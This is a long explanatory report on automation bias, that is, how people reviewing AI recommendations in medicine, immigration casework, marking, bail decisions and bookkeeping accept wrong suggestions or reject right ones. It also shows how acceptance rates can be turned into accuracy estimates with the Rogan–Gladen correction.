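If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. In a related statistical model of this experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and more under time pressure. Averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, so this influence is a problem only if people give bad advice as much weight as good advice.

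Radiographers, who take X-ray images and in some posts also interpret them, lost little accuracy when a real AI system gave them wrong suggestions. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, used a system that had done well in laboratory testing but was right on only 12 of the 21 clinical examinations in their study. The 94 participants, 54 of them students, judged up to three examinations each. They gave an answer before any AI feedback, another after seeing a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on, and a third after seeing its diagnosis.

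When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among qualified radiographers. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 and 14.7 points. The overall effect was therefore positive, even though the AI was wrong on more than 40% of the examinations. One reason may be that the AI made its mistakes on examinations that people were better at reading. Before seeing any feedback, participants were right 62% of the time on the examinations that the AI got wrong and only 49% of the time on those it got right. Human and AI errors usually overlap, so this pattern is unusual, and with only 21 examinations it may be due to chance.

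*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a large difference between trainees and fully trained clinicians. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians written records of children, two with AI support and two without. The software highlighted behaviour relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right and fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. When the suggestion was right, the fully trained clinicians were right only 56% of the time.

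The percentages imply that only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. One different answer would have moved the trainees' result by 25 percentage points. The study is consistent with other evidence that inexperienced reviewers are more vulnerable to wrong suggestions, but it is far too small to show that trained clinicians do better with a wrong suggestion than with a right one.

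### The results side by side

The third column of the table gives the condition with which each result compares accuracy under wrong suggestions.

| Source | Reviewers | Compared with | Accuracy in that condition | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | Right suggestions | 79.7% | 19.8% | −59.9 |
| | Moderately experienced radiologists | Right suggestions | 81.3% | 24.8% | −56.5 |
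| | Very experienced radiologists | Right suggestions | 82.3% | 45.5% | −36.8 |
| Leroy and colleagues | Trainees | Right suggestions | 68.8% | 0% (4 decisions) | −68.8 |
| | Trained clinicians | Right suggestions | 56.3% | 66.7% (6 decisions) | +10.4 |
| Qazi and colleagues | AI-trained physicians | Unmodified suggestions | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) | −14.0 (adjusted) |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Physicians and final-year students | Suggestions 90% right | 81.5% | 58.3% | −23.1 |
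| AuntMinnie | Mammogram readers, missed cancers | No suggestions | 71% | 39% | −32 |
| | Mammogram readers, false alarms | No suggestions | 21% | 39% | +18 |
| Rainey and colleagues | Student radiographers | Own first answers | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| | Qualified radiographers | Own first answers | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | Own earlier answers | not comparable | not comparable | 7% reversal rate |

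Only the mammogram readers and the radiographers have an unaided accuracy figure for the same cases, so only those rows isolate the harm from wrong suggestions. Their losses are 32 points or less. The largest losses in the table all come from comparing accuracy with wrong suggestions to accuracy with right ones, so part of each loss is the benefit of right suggestions.

Less experienced reviewers lost more accuracy in several of these experiments, but not in all. Schlicker and colleagues found that physicians' experience did not affect their results, and in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, years of experience did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Even where experience helps, it may not help enough, since Dratsch's very experienced radiologists still ended with the wrong category in more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. The profession and the task probably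 matter too. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot in which the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgement.

### From the laboratory to practice

An experiment's overall error rate should not be applied to practice, because the researchers chose how many suggestions would be wrong. Sánchez notes that 12 errors in 40 cases is a far higher error rate than that of AI systems in clinical use. Reviewers' accuracy when suggestions are wrong is more useful, provided it is weighted by how often the real system errs.

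How much wrong suggestions lower the mammogram readers' overall sensitivity depends on the share of cancers the AI misses. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set, or 35%, so a 32-point loss on those cancers lowers overall sensitivity by about 11 points. To make up for that, the AI would have to improve detection of the remaining cancers by about 17 points. If a system missed 10% of cancers, the same 32-point loss would lower overall sensitivity by about 3 points, and a gain of less than 4 points on the rest would make up for it.

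Large trials can find a clear benefit even if automation bias is present. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups. Because the trial measured screening as a whole, it does not rule out that radiologists overlooked more of the cancers that the AI missed, but any such loss was smaller than the gain in detecting other cancers.

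It is harder to say whether the catch rate itself carries over. Reviewers at work may do worse than in an experiment because they are tired or rushed, and months of correct suggestions build more trust than the ten in Dratsch's experiment. They may also do better, since their mistakes have consequences and they can often examine the patient, read the notes or ask a colleague. Small details can also change the result. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, wrong AI results misled radiologists less when they believed the results would be deleted rather than kept in the patient's file.

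False rejections need as much attention as missed errors, but many experiments report little about them. In the first block of the heart-sound study, nine of ten suggestions were right, yet participants were correct only 81% of the time. Even if all of them missed the one wrong suggestion, they must have rejected at least 9% of the right ones. If they rejected right suggestions at that rate while using an AI that really was 96% accurate, and caught 58% of its errors as they did in the last block, they would let about 17 errors through in 1,000 cases and add at least 91 of their own. Accepting every suggestion would produce 40 errors. Doctors who can examine the patient should do better than people listening to isolated recordings, but a hospital would have to measure false rejections as well as the catch rate to find out.

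The failure to notice a deteriorating system has a parallel in practice. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers did, they found it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see these alerts one patient at a time, which makes a pattern hard to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for detecting such failures, because they can monitor results across many patients.

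## Finding out why reviewers accept wrong suggestions or reject correct ones

An organisation whose reviewers miss many wrong suggestions has to find out why, because different causes need different remedies. The accounts clerk might accept "travel" for the café receipt because she does not know the filing rules, because she did not look at the receipt, or because correcting the entry takes longer than accepting it. Teaching her the rules would not help if the cause is a slow correction form.

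Diagnosis starts with a sample of past decisions for which the organisation now knows the right answer. The sample should include wrong suggestions that reviewers accepted and correct ones they rejected. The two groups should be analysed separately, because a change that reduces one type of error often increases the other.

### Errors that reviewers do not recognise

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 people, which the *International AI Safety Report* cites as evidence of automation bias. On each screen, online workers in the United States saw a table from a company report and a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as the company's emissions from purchased electricity in 2020. They judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, and they modelled the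 wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in the same task.

Each participant saw ten tables. The researchers used the first three for an experimental treatment and scored only the other seven. Four of those seven came with a wrong suggestion and three with a correct one. Participants judged about two-thirds of these suggestions correctly.

Participants' success depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of errors such as a swapped digit, and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Lack of knowledge also led to false rejections. One suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of accounting for purchased electricity,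 and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

Haste does not explain these results. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they answered correctly or not, and almost the same time on wrong suggestions as on right ones. But each percentage comes from a few tables at most, so some of the differences may be due to those particular tables.

An organisation can sort the errors its reviewers missed in the same way, by the knowledge needed to catch each one. If most of them require the same specialist knowledge, the reviewers probably lack it. If the reviewers also miss errors that anyone could see, such as a "travel" receipt that lists a sandwich and a coffee, the cause is more likely to be inattention, lack of effort or too much trust in the machine.

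### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Beck and colleagues tested three possible influences on reviewers by random assignment:

- Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- Half saw three right suggestions at the start, and half saw three wrong ones.
- Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

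Combining these conditions gave eight groups, an arrangement called a factorial design. It lets researchers compare everyone who had to type corrections with everyone who did not, with the other two conditions balanced between them. The researchers also measured participants' attitudes to AI, which they could not assign.

| Condition | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
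| Had to type corrections | Lower | Lower | 68%, against 66% without |
| Saw three wrong suggestions first | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Could earn a bonus | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Had a more favourable attitude to AI | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Having to type a correction made people reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but replaced fewer correct answers with wrong ones. On balance, they were slightly more accurate, but Beck and colleagues found no difference once they adjusted for participants' characteristics. The researchers describe the tendency to under-report errors to avoid work as weak.

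The balance between the two effects depends on how often the recommender is right. In this experiment most of the scored suggestions were wrong, so a fall in the catch rate added many errors. If a recommender is right 90% of the time and reviewers repair every error they catch, a one-point fall in the catch rate adds one error per 1,000 cases, while a one-point fall in the false rejection rate removes nine. Requiring extra work to reject a suggestion could therefore reduce total errors, but it would still do more harm than good if the errors it lets through are much more serious than the ones it prevents.

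### The Home Office's immigration tool

Such errors can be very serious in immigration enforcement. The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies fixed rules, not machine learning, to people's records and recommends enforcement steps, such as preparing to remove someone from the country. A caseworker then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

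The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials for the tool through freedom of information requests. According to Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), caseworkers who accept a recommendation to prepare a removal do not have to explain why. Those who reject one must choose a reason from a drop-down menu and can add a written explanation. They must also update other Home Office systems so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again. Caseworkers have five days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection.

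The Home Office sensibly asks for reasons so that it can find faults in the rules and the data. But its own evaluation found that staff chose the catch-all reason, "not listed", disproportionately often, and recommended revising the menu. When reviewers have to give a reason that nobody can interpret, they spend effort on it and the organisation learns very little.

In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Privacy International argues that these "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to rubber-stamp recommendations, particularly when the department is trying to clear a backlog. It also argues that the human review may be too superficial to satisfy Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means.

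The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), from an earlier dispute about the tool, records the Home Office's position that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant, that staff are free to reject recommendations, and that there are no targets for how many they accept. The Home Office also said that an accepted recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system. Accepting therefore creates work too, so the drop-down menu alone does not show which choice is quicker. An organisation with a similar process should time both routes from the first click to the last.

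The ICO accepted this account in November 2024, nine months before the complaint, when it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold documents. It was not deciding whether the review met data protection law. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published decision on the complaint. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still lists IPIC among the tools on trial or in use.

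The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) criticises the Home Office over a different system, Helios, a border control system that went live in October 2024 without a dedicated way for staff to report inaccurate records. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer make the changes. The Home Office acknowledged that other staff may have left errors unreported because they did not know how to report them. Helios illustrates how errors can survive after somebody has noticed them, although it is not a case of people reviewing AI recommendations.

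The two sides of the IPIC dispute disagree about whether the review is meaningful. Neither has published the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers reject, which is the figure that would help most. A caseworker could look at every case and still catch very few errors. But a drop-down menu may not deter a caseworker who cares about the outcome from rejecting a recommendation.

### First impressions, bonuses and attitudes to AI

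In Beck and colleagues' experiment, seeing the AI fail early did not seem to make people more careful. Those who started with three wrong suggestions handled the next seven about as well as those who started with three right ones. They may have judged each table on its own, or arrived with opinions about AI that three examples could not change. Some may not have noticed that the first suggestions were wrong. The result fits the heart-sound study, in which most doctors did not notice a much longer decline.

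The bonus made no clear difference either. It was small and most people had no chance of winning it, so a more generous scheme might have worked. But money can't help reviewers who don't understand the rules, and the low catch rate for errors that depended on the rules suggests that poor understanding was part of the problem.

Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views rejected more suggestions, including more correct ones, and were more accurate overall. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

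Sceptics may not make better reviewers where AI suggestions are more accurate. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favours anyone who tends to reject them. In an invented example, a sceptic catches 70% of errors and rejects 30% of correct suggestions, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 20%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic judges 70% of all suggestions correctly and the enthusiast about 69%. If one in ten is wrong, the sceptic scores 70% and the enthusiast 78%. An organisation therefore needs to know how accurate its own AI suggestions are before it chooses reviewers by attitude.

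### Why reviewers miss rare errors more often

A good recommender creates a further difficulty because its errors are rare, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images of objects. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. As tools became rarer, the volunteers gave up searching sooner.

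If reviewers missed wrong suggestions at the same rates, their catch rate would fall from 93% to 70% as the recommender's accuracy rose from 50% to 99%. They would still miss fewer errors, 3 per 1,000 cases instead of 35, because there would be far fewer to miss. Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as the recommender improves, but the effect does not make an accurate recommender worse than an inaccurate one.

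Some of these misses are slips of the hand. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that people used to answering "no" often pressed the button before they could stop themselves, and that they caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. In later experiments with more complicated images, similar to baggage X-rays, many misses remained even when people could go back. An organisation can look for slips by checking how often reviewers reopen a case just after accepting the AI's suggestion, if its software lets them.

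Beck and colleagues' participants saw wrong suggestions on more than half of the scored tables, so they may have caught a larger share of errors than they would in ordinary work.

### Time pressure

The evidence is mixed on whether a heavy workload causes missed errors, though managers often blame it. In the pathology experiment described earlier, time pressure made experts' errors larger but no more frequent. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

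In their own experiment, which had no time limit, the time people took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (below 0.04). After adjustment for other characteristics, slower participants did catch more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Average time per case is therefore a poor measure of care. A slow reviewer may be thorough or confused. Comparing the same reviewers' catch rates for similar cases on busy and quiet days is more informative.

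People may also reduce their effort without pressure from management. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If most of the errors an organisation's reviewers miss were displayed with high confidence, reduced effort is a likely cause.

### The AI label and the reviewer's experience

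Reviewers sometimes accept an obvious error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A list beside it stated which of the five parts of the answer were right, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. For some teachers the fair mark was 8, so the existing mark was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the existing mark was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

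The teachers then gave their own marks. When the existing mark was too harsh, their marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if the existing mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the existing mark was too lenient, the gap was larger, at 1.8 to 1.9 points, and the label made no significant difference.

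These teachers deferred somewhat more to a machine than to a person, but only when the machine was strict. The X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues found no such difference in doctors' accuracy, so the effect of the AI label probably depends on the task. Much of the teachers' error was unrelated to the label, since they also left a large part of a colleague's mistake in place.

It is less clear why the harsh AI mark carried more weight. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief that the strict AI was competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human marker in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They asked about these beliefs only after teachers had given their marks, and they present the analysis as suggestive.

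The effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. For harsh marks, the effect was clear among teachers under 51 (0.46 points) and those confident with technology (0.49 points), but not among older or less confident teachers. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the margins of error overlap. In several of the medical experiments, however, experienced reviewers were better at resisting wrong suggestions, so an organisation should compare its own senior and junior staff instead of assuming that seniority is a safeguard.

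Organisations should also check the direction of the errors their reviewers miss. If a school looks only at average marks, harsh and lenient mistakes might cancel out, and it might never notice that teachers are letting the AI's harsh mistakes stand.

### Rejections that make decisions worse

To study wrong rejections, it is useful to start with the share of all rejections that were justified. In the month described at the start, the accounts clerk rejected 58 suggestions, 40 of which were wrong, so 69% of her rejections were justified. If she had rejected suggestions at random, only about 10% of her rejections would have been justified, because about 10% of all suggestions were wrong.

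When there are only two possible answers, review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the rejections are justified. Suppose a recommender is right 90% of the time and a reviewer rejects 60% of its wrong suggestions and 10% of its right ones. She is much better than chance at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, but in 1,000 cases she makes 60 justified rejections and 90 unjustified ones, which raises the number of errors from 100 to 130.

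An experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, summarised in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs, shows how interventions can do harm. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers chose human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's, so any difference in how the students treated the two came from the source, not the content.

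When students had to accept the estimate as it stood, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points, and they also felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, though the loss was not statistically significant for estimates from the model alone. Students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to change them less.

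The students saw only a short profile, so they probably knew little that the model had not already taken into account. Overconfidence may have added to the problem. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own accuracy.

Professionals can make the same mistake when the stakes are real. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommends release or detention, and the judge can override it. The overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed an offence or missed a court date if released. The paper addresses this by comparing judges who had received similar mixes of cases.

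They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. An average across all the judges would have hidden this minority, so an organisation should calculate the share of justified rejections separately for each reviewer who has rejected enough suggestions to give a reliable figure.

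### When reviewers know something the AI does not

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also found that the successful judges were more likely than the others to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. This suggests testing any rejection by asking what information the reviewer had that the recommender lacked.

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had such knowledge. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. To help them decide, a model uses public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault corrupted some of the model's inputs, so the workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers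 had seen and the decisions they had made.

The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval, which is a bigger obstacle than a drop-down menu. They had no warning of the fault, but they knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account. They could also look up the family's history, so a score that did not fit it might have struck them as odd. The doctors in the heart-sound study had only the recording and the AI's suggestion to go on.

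De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model should have produced, regardless of what later happened to the child. Their result shows that workers resisted many miscalculated scores, but not that the workers' final decisions were right. A score that clashes with the file may also be easier to spot than an error that a correctly working model makes on a difficult case.

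An organisation can apply the same test by asking reviewers to name the fact behind each rejection and checking whether the recommender already had it. The accounts clerk might reject "travel" because she knows the café has moved out of the station, or because last week's "travel" suggestion was wrong. If her rejections are right mainly when she has a fact the recommender lacked, the recommender is missing information. If she usually has no such fact and her rejections are often wrong, she is probably trusting her own judgement too much.

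## Working out what an acceptance rate says about accuracy

Many organisations know little about their reviews beyond how often reviewers accept the AI's suggestions. This rate can be much higher than the share of suggestions that are right. In the month described at the start, the accounts clerk accepted 94% of suggestions and 90% were right, so a manager who used the acceptance rate to estimate accuracy would have been close. But the same clerk would still accept about 83% of suggestions from a recommender that was right only 60% of the time.

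### How acceptance depends on accuracy

Right suggestions make up a share a of the total, and reviewers accept a share 1 − f of them. Wrong suggestions make up the other 1 − a, and reviewers accept a share 1 − r of those. The acceptance rate is therefore a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − r), which rearranges to

**A = (1 − r) + a(r − f)**

The acceptance rate would be 1 − r if every suggestion were wrong and 1 − f if every suggestion were right. It rises with accuracy at a rate of r − f, the difference between how often reviewers reject wrong suggestions and how often they reject right ones. For the clerk, r − f is 38 points, so a ten-point gain in accuracy raises acceptance by 3.8 points. If a reviewer rejects right and wrong suggestions equally often, the acceptance rate is the same whatever the accuracy.

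The same problem arises when the reviewer is another AI. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a language model that marks every answer as correct gives a score of 100%, no matter how many answers are actually correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated checker that found only about a fifth of the error patterns in AI agents handling transactions, and concludes that a near-zero rate of flagged errors does not show how common errors are.

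### One observed number and three unknowns

In these three cases, the reviewer rejects 2% of right suggestions and repairs every error she catches.

| Suggestion accuracy | Catch rate | Acceptance rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 60% | 90% | 93% |
| 87% | 20% | 96% | 88% |
| 60% | 10% | 95% | 63% |

The case with the best decisions has the lowest acceptance rate. In the second case, the recommender is just as good, but a less careful reviewer raises acceptance by five points and lowers final accuracy by five points. In the third case, more than a third of the final decisions are wrong, yet acceptance is almost the same as in the second.

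A manager who sees only the acceptance rate has one equation with three unknowns (a, r and f). An acceptance rate of 95% could come from a perfect recommender and a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of its suggestions, or from a recommender that is always wrong and a reviewer who catches 5% of its errors.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out the range of final accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate when decisions have two possible answers. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten cases and a reviewer accepts seven of its suggestions. If she accepts the seven right ones, final accuracy is 100%. If she accepts all three wrong ones and four of the right ones, it is 40%. If she cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones, it averages 58%. An acceptance rate that matches the AI's accuracy therefore does not prove that the reviewer is judging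 its suggestions well.

An acceptance rate is more informative when the organisation knows the recommender's accuracy from another source. If 87% of suggestions are right and reviewers accept 96%, they must be accepting wrong suggestions in at least 9% of all cases. Schoeffer and colleagues' analysis also implies that, with two possible answers, review must be making decisions worse if the acceptance rate is below 2a − 1, where a is the recommender's accuracy. For this recommender, that limit is 74%.

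### Estimating accuracy with the Rogan–Gladen correction

An organisation that has measured r and f, for example with planted errors and a check of rejected suggestions, can solve the formula for accuracy:

**a = (A + r − 1) ÷ (r − f)**

For the clerk, this gives (0.942 + 0.40 − 1) ÷ 0.38, or 90%, which is correct.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening. A screening test misses some people who are ill and wrongly flags some who are healthy, so the share who test positive usually differs from the share who are ill. Here the reviewer is the test, an accepted suggestion is a positive result, and a right suggestion is a person with the disease. The test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, corresponds to 1 − f, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, corresponds to r.

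*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. An earlier study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates reduces the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the earlier study had measured specificity on only 32 people.

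### Why the estimate becomes unstable

The formula divides by r − f, so errors in the other figures affect the result more as the catch rate (r) approaches the false rejection rate (f). The table shows this for the three cases above.

| True accuracy | Catch rate | Shift in the estimate if acceptance is off by 1 point | 95% margin from 1,000 suggestions | Estimate if the catch rate used is 5 points too low | Estimate if it is 5 points too high |
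|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 60% | 1.7 points | ±3 points | 86% | 88% |
| 87% | 20% | 5.6 points | ±7 points | 82% | 90% |
| 60% | 10% | 12.5 points | ±17 points | −7% | 75% |

A negative accuracy is impossible, so Edwards and colleagues explain that getting one means the assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed data. When r equals f, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

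The margins in the table hold only if the organisation knows r and f exactly. If it had measured them on 200 wrong and 200 right suggestions, the margin in the second case would grow from 7 to about 12 points. Most of the increase comes from uncertainty about f, because most of the suggestions are right.

The reviewer's error rates must also be measured on recommendations from the same recommender. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the quality of AI graders with Youden's J, which equals r − f. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for answers from one model but only 0.09 for answers from another. Correcting both models' scores with the grader's error rates for one of them could make the worse model look better.

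The accounts office could make this mistake when it replaces its recommender. Suppose the old one was 87% accurate and the clerk caught 60% of its errors. The new one is only 80% accurate, and its errors are subtler, so she catches 30%. Acceptance rises from 90% to 92%. If the office still assumes a 60% catch rate, it will estimate that the new recommender is 90% accurate, an improvement on the old one. The accuracy of the final decisions has actually fallen from 93% to 84%.

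### Do people rely more on a more accurate AI?

Treating acceptance as a sign of accuracy assumes that people rely on AI more when it is right. Green and Chen (2019) tested this assumption with online workers in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They asked 1,156 people to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss a court date before trial, and 732 to estimate the risk that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 real cases. Some worked alone, and the rest saw a statistical model's estimate in one of five formats.

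Green and Chen measured how far the model shifted each prediction from what people predicted without it. They compared this influence with how well the model had done on that case, once for each combination of two tasks and five formats. Only one of the ten comparisons showed people relying more on the model when it did better. Three showed them relying on it less when it did better, and six showed no clear relationship.

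This was a demanding test because a sensible forecast of a 30% risk scores badly whenever the event happens, even though nobody could have known beforehand that it would. The participants were not judges or loan officers. The model also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice a switch to a better one.

In the formats where people copied the model's estimate more often, their predictions tended to be more accurate. The model outperformed people, so copying it helped even though they could not tell when it was wrong. Acceptance and final accuracy can therefore rise together even when reviewers catch hardly any of the model's errors.

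A newer set of experiments varied the AI's accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which 420 students answered reasoning questions with two possible answers, then received AI advice on five of them. For each student, the AI was either right on all of the first four or wrong on all four. On the fifth, which the student had confidently answered correctly, it recommended the wrong answer. Some students discussed each question with the AI, while others saw only a one-line recommendation. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

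| | After four right suggestions | After four wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answer shown after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answer not shown | 38% | 48% |
| One-line recommendation, correct answer shown | 25% | 6% |
| One-line recommendation, correct answer not shown | 19% | 16% |

Students took the AI's record into account when they learned the correct answers, but without that feedback the record made no significant difference. In another experiment without feedback, students were unsure about the final question and adopted the AI's answer about 90% of the time, whatever its record.

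Review at work often resembles the conditions without feedback, since the clerk may never learn which of her receipts were wrong. But feedback also led students to accept suggestions based on the AI's past accuracy rather than the quality of the suggestion in front of them. Those who had seen the AI succeed four times caught its next error only 33% of the time in conversation, compared with 79% among those who had seen it fail.

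People were better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones when they had knowledge of their own. In the experiment with unsure students, the first four questions were ones they had felt confident about. When the AI disagreed with them on these, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was right and 53% if it was wrong, even without feedback. The difference, r − f, is 30 points, which is enough for acceptance to carry some information about accuracy. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue as persuasively as it could, so an ordinary recommender may produce different rates.

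Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is may not change how they use it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), such information changed what people believed about an AI's accuracy but made no meaningful difference to how they used its recommendations.

### What a rise or fall in acceptance can mean

In the first of the three cases, accuracy is 87%, the catch rate is 60% and the false rejection rate is 2%. The acceptance rate rises by 0.58 points for each point accuracy rises, by 0.13 points for each point the catch rate falls, and by 0.87 points for each point the false rejection rate falls. It is therefore most sensitive to how often reviewers reject correct suggestions.

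Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 90% to 93%. If this is because the AI's accuracy improved from 87% to 92%, final accuracy has risen from 93% to 95%. But acceptance would rise by the same amount if the AI's accuracy stayed at 87% and the reviewer went from catching 60% of its errors to catching 38%. Final accuracy would then fall to 90%.

The table lists four possible causes of a rise in the acceptance rate and the signs we would expect from each. These expectations come from reasoning, and real causes often overlap.

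| Cause | Review time | Differences between reviewers | Acceptance by AI confidence | Later reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better suggestions | Little change at first | Everyone accepts more | Largest rise where confidence was low | Fewer |
| Less careful review | Shorter | Some people's rates rise much more than others' | Similar at high and low confidence | More |
| Easier cases | Shorter | Rises for everyone who gets the easier cases | Steady at each level, but more cases at high confidence | Fewer |
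| Changed screen or default | Changes on the release date | Rises only for people with the new screen | Rises at every level | More, if people now check less |

A fall in the acceptance rate can have the opposite causes, or reviewers may tire of advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that experts engaged less over time with an AI that advised them continuously. Their acceptance declined less when the AI sometimes withheld its advice.

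Changing what people see on the screen can greatly change the acceptance rate, even when the model stays the same. In one of Green and Chen's formats, people learned the real outcome after each prediction. On the bail task, 42.9% matched the model's estimate on their first prediction, but only about 26% did so on later ones. The feedback showed only whether each defendant had broken the terms of release, and many participants responded by predicting risks of 0% or 100%. Their predictions were less accurate than those of people who saw the model's estimate without feedback.

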